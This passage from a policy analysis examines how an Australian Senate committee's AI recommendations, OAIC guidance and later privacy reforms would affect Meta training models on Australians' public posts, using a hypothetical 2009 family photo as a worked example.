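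Recommendation 1 has therefore returned in a much narrower form. The November announcement contains nothing like Recommendation 2's mixture of principles and examples. The government has, in a sense, come closest to adopting Recommendation 3, because it now plans special duties for model developers. But it defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Many general-purpose models may therefore escape the duties, and whether Meta's do will depend on where the law sets the threshold.

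The government's reasons have also changed. The duties Xinhua lists cover testing and security, and a company could meet all of them without telling Australians whether it had trained a model on their Facebook posts.

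## What the report recommended on privacy and training data

The committee's only recommendation about the Privacy Act, Australia's main privacy law, would not have affected Meta's use of people's posts. In Recommendation 11, the committee asked the government to carry out the proposals on automated decision-making from a recent review of the Act. These included Proposal 19.3, a right to request "meaningful information" about how an organisation makes "substantially automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effect".

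Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan. Claybaugh had described training AI models on public posts. When Meta trains a model on a photo, it isn't deciding anything about the person in it. The rights in Proposal 19.3 therefore wouldn't let people find out whether Meta had used their photos, or stop it from doing so.

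The recommendation fits its chapter, the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* (chapter 5 of the final report), which is mostly about biased or unexplained decisions, especially by government. The chapter mentions Claybaugh's subject once, where Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, wanted developers to declare their data sources, partly because they so often train AI on personal information collected for a different purpose. This was very close to the senators' complaint about Meta, but the committee did not turn it into a privacy recommendation.

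### What the committee could have asked for

The review contained more relevant ideas, including a test requiring companies to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, a right to object to a particular use of that information, and a right to have it erased.

The Australian Government had responded to the review in its *Government Response* (2023). According to the law firm Clayton Utz's *Australian privacy law reforms 01*, it agreed to 38 of the 116 proposals and agreed "in principle" to another 68, which meant more consultation and an impact analysis before a final decision. The three proposals on automated decisions were among the 38. In its only recommendation on the Privacy Act, the committee therefore urged the government to do what it had already agreed to do.

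The smaller parties didn't fill the gap. The Australian Greens backed Recommendation 11 and wanted fully automated decisions allowed only where they left the people affected better off. They did not ask for a fair and reasonable test, a right to object or a right to erasure, which is surprising given how hard Shoebridge had pressed Claybaugh on consent. Their closest recommendation dealt with the creative industries, where companies were treating contracts from before generative AI as permission to train on people's voices and writing. Facebook users have much the same problem with old terms of service, but the recommendation covered only creative work.

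In his additional comments, Senator David Pocock (2024) criticised Google, Meta and Amazon and called for more transparency about the sources of language models' content. His four recommendations were about mandatory guardrails, AI in election material, a safety centre and copyright. The opposition senators proposed no alternative recommendations.

The Australian Senate committee's majority made three recommendations on copyright. Recommendation 8 was that the government keep consulting creative workers and rightsholders about the "unprecedented theft" of their work, through the existing Copyright and AI Reference Group. Recommendation 9 was that developers be required to disclose their use of copyrighted works in training, and to license and pay for them. Recommendation 10 was for urgent consultation on paying creators when companies sell AI output based on the creators' work.

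Recommendation 9 is much stronger than anything the committee proposed for ordinary users. It would give a novelist disclosure and payment. Claybaugh's evidence was mainly about people who post on Facebook, and the committee recommended neither for them on privacy grounds. The committee may have thought privacy reform was already under way, since the government had introduced a privacy bill in September 2024. It had also heard a great deal from the creative industries.

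### A family photo from 2009

Suppose a parent posted a public photo of a four-year-old on Facebook in 2009, with the child named in the caption, and Meta later used the photo to train a model. The child would have turned 19 in 2024 and might never have had a Facebook account. Claybaugh had conceded that Meta would use such photos.

The OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models* is the best guide to what the Privacy Act required in 2024. The OAIC, the privacy regulator, published it on 21 October, five weeks before the final report. It explains how the regulator interprets the Act, and a court could disagree.

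The Privacy Act applies to foreign companies that do business in Australia, and a picture of an identifiable person counts as personal information. A company that collected personal information for one purpose can use it for another only with consent or under an exception. The OAIC treats providing the service as a social media company's primary purpose for collecting personal information, even if the company had other plans for it.

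The most relevant exception applies when the person would reasonably expect the new use and that use is related to the original purpose. For "sensitive" information, which can include a photo that reveals someone's race or health, the new use must be *directly* related to the original purpose.

Consent must be informed, voluntary, current and specific. According to the OAIC, a company should not treat broad agreement to its privacy policy as consent to AI training.

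The guidance includes an example that closely resembles Meta's case, though it does not name Meta. In the example, a social media company that has collected posts since 2010 updates its privacy policy in 2024 and trains a language model on the posts, planning to license the model to others. The OAIC says the Act would not permit this use of the posts if the link to the original purpose was too tenuous and users would not reasonably have expected it. A new privacy policy will generally not be enough to change what people expected when they posted. The company could instead remove identifying details, or seek consent by telling users about the plan and giving them enough time and an easy way to remove their posts.

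Applying this to the photo requires inference, but Meta's position looks weak. Hardly any parent in 2009 could have expected the picture to help train a chatbot. If the child's face suggests an ethnic background, the stricter rule probably applies too. A parent can usually consent for a small child, but using Facebook in 2009 was not specific consent to AI training.

Meta could argue that the photo was public, though the OAIC warns developers not to assume that they can train on whatever people post publicly, particularly when somebody else posted it. A better argument is that training improves Facebook itself, where people can use Meta's chatbot, because the OAIC is more sympathetic to a company improving its own service than to one commercialising a model elsewhere. But Meta also offers its models elsewhere. In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission's Harnessing data and digital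 technology inquiry* (2025), Meta says that Llama has been downloaded more than a billion times and that IBM offers the models to its business customers. It is hard to see how distributing models this way relates to sharing a picture of a four-year-old with friends.

This casts doubt on Claybaugh's suggestion that differences in the law explained why Europeans had an opt-out and Australians did not, though it is not a finding that Meta broke the law. About six weeks after she testified, the OAIC advised developers who could not clearly meet the test to seek consent "and/or" offer a meaningful opt-out. Elsewhere the same guidance uses "and", so it is unclear whether an opt-out alone would be enough. Existing Australian law may have required more than Meta was offering, and the committee could have recommended that the OAIC investigate without waiting for new legislation.

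Going by the wording of each proposal, the likely effects on the 2009 photo are as follows:

- **Recommendation 11:** None, unless someone later used the model to make an important decision about the child. Even then, the explanation might not mention the photo.
- **Recommendations 8 and 10:** None directly. Both are about consulting the creative industries.
- **Recommendation 9:** Some, on paper. Family snapshots are copyrighted works too, and the copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture. But Facebook's terms give the company a free licence to use what people post, so Meta might say it already had permission. The child, who didn't take the photo, would gain nothing.
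- **Recommendations 1 to 3:** Better records for a regulator, but the duty to obtain data legally leads straight back to the Privacy Act.
- **A fair and reasonable test:** Meta would have had to defend the use itself, whatever its privacy policy said. It might still have won, for instance by showing that its safeguards made harm very unlikely.
- **A right to object:** If Meta had to honour objections, the parent could have left the photo public and refused the training. This is the closest match to what Europeans had.
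- **A right to erasure:** This would do little for the parent, who can already delete the post. It could matter more to the child, who doesn't control the account, if the right covered other people's posts. Models already trained on it would probably stay as they were.

The committee recommended none of the last three, although they would probably have done the most for this family.

### What the government has done since

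Parliament passed the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 at about the time the committee reported. Ford writes in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* that the Act gave the regulator new enforcement powers, provided for a children's online privacy code and let people sue over serious invasions of privacy. The right to sue would probably not help the family in the example much, because they would struggle to show that training on one photo among billions was a serious invasion.

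The Act also deals with part of Recommendation 11. In its April 2026 response to the committee, the Australian Government says that from 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make and what kinds of personal information they use to make them. This only adds information to privacy policies that users weren't reading. The committee deserves little credit for the change, because the bill was already before Parliament.

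The government's support for proposal 19.3 seems to have weakened. It agreed to the proposal in 2023, but its 2026 response said it was only "considering" the idea, as part of its work on automated decisions in government services. A right limited to those services would not help someone turned down by a bank or an employer. The committee's decision to name this proposal therefore looks more useful now than it did at the time.

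In response to Recommendations 8 to 10, the government said it had consulted the reference group about licensing, the copyright status of AI-generated material and cheaper ways to enforce copyright, possibly including a small claims forum. It also ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers copy protected works for training without permission. But the response does not commit to making developers disclose the copyrighted works they use, which was the main demand in Recommendation 9. Without disclosure, many creators won't know whether they have a claim to enforce.

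The larger privacy changes reappeared on 31 August 2026, when the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, released a draft law for comment. The Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) lists a fair and reasonable test, a right to make large platforms erase personal information, and stricter standards for consent, with no hidden terms or "take-it-or-leave-it conditions". It does not list a general right to object among the main measures.

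The test could matter a good deal for AI training. Ford, who works for the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, expects companies to have to weigh people's reasonable expectations, the sensitivity of the information, the risk of harm and whether the use is proportionate. The first two would count against training on the 2009 photo. Meta would presumably argue that its safeguards keep the risk of harm low.

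The bill is still a draft. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation page, *Privacy Reform* (2026), describes it as subject to further consideration by government. Comments closed on 18 September, and the bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by early December.

### Meta's case on privacy reform

In its June 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, Meta said it supported the Privacy Act review and many of its recommendations, but warned that recent developments were putting Australia "out of step with international norms" and discouraging investment in AI. It wanted the Act to stay flexible, specifying the results companies must achieve and letting them choose the methods. It also wanted the Act's objectives to include innovation and economic interests, and the privacy commissioner to be required to take them into account.

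Some of Meta's argument is reasonable. For example, it said that a law requiring a particular type of encryption would soon be out of date, whereas one requiring adequate security would not. It also argued that broad consent requirements could damage safety work, because people could refuse to let a platform process the data it uses to protect children. That is a good reason to exempt safety systems from such requirements, but not to train a chatbot on the posts of people who object.

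The appeal to international norms is awkward for Meta because it had treated Europeans and Australians differently. In its submission, Meta even called the right to erasure one of the "laudable aspects" of European law, though it wanted other parts of that law changed.

Meta also defended training on posts more fully than it had at the hearing. It said that texts without personal information, such as legislation, can't teach a model how people talk about culture or new trends. It also argued that artificial data is no substitute, because a model has to learn from real data before it can produce any. Both points are plausible, but Meta didn't estimate how much worse its models would be if some Australians opted out, though its experience in Europe might have allowed it to.

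The Productivity Commission seems to have been unconvinced that the existing rules were enough. In an apparent extract from its final report, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2025), the Commission says consent and notification can become a "tick box" exercise and recommends a duty to deal with personal information fairly and reasonably. Such a duty is close to the kind of law Meta had asked for, since it sets a result and leaves the method to the company. But it could be much harder for Meta to satisfy than a requirement to update its privacy policy.

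It is unclear whether Meta now lets Australians object to training on their public posts. In the submission, Meta wrote that people should have "meaningful transparency and control" over how companies use their data, and it described tools for adjusting advertisements, downloading information and deleting details from chats with its AI. It did not mention an opt-out from training, though it would have had good reason to if Australians had gained one by June 2025.
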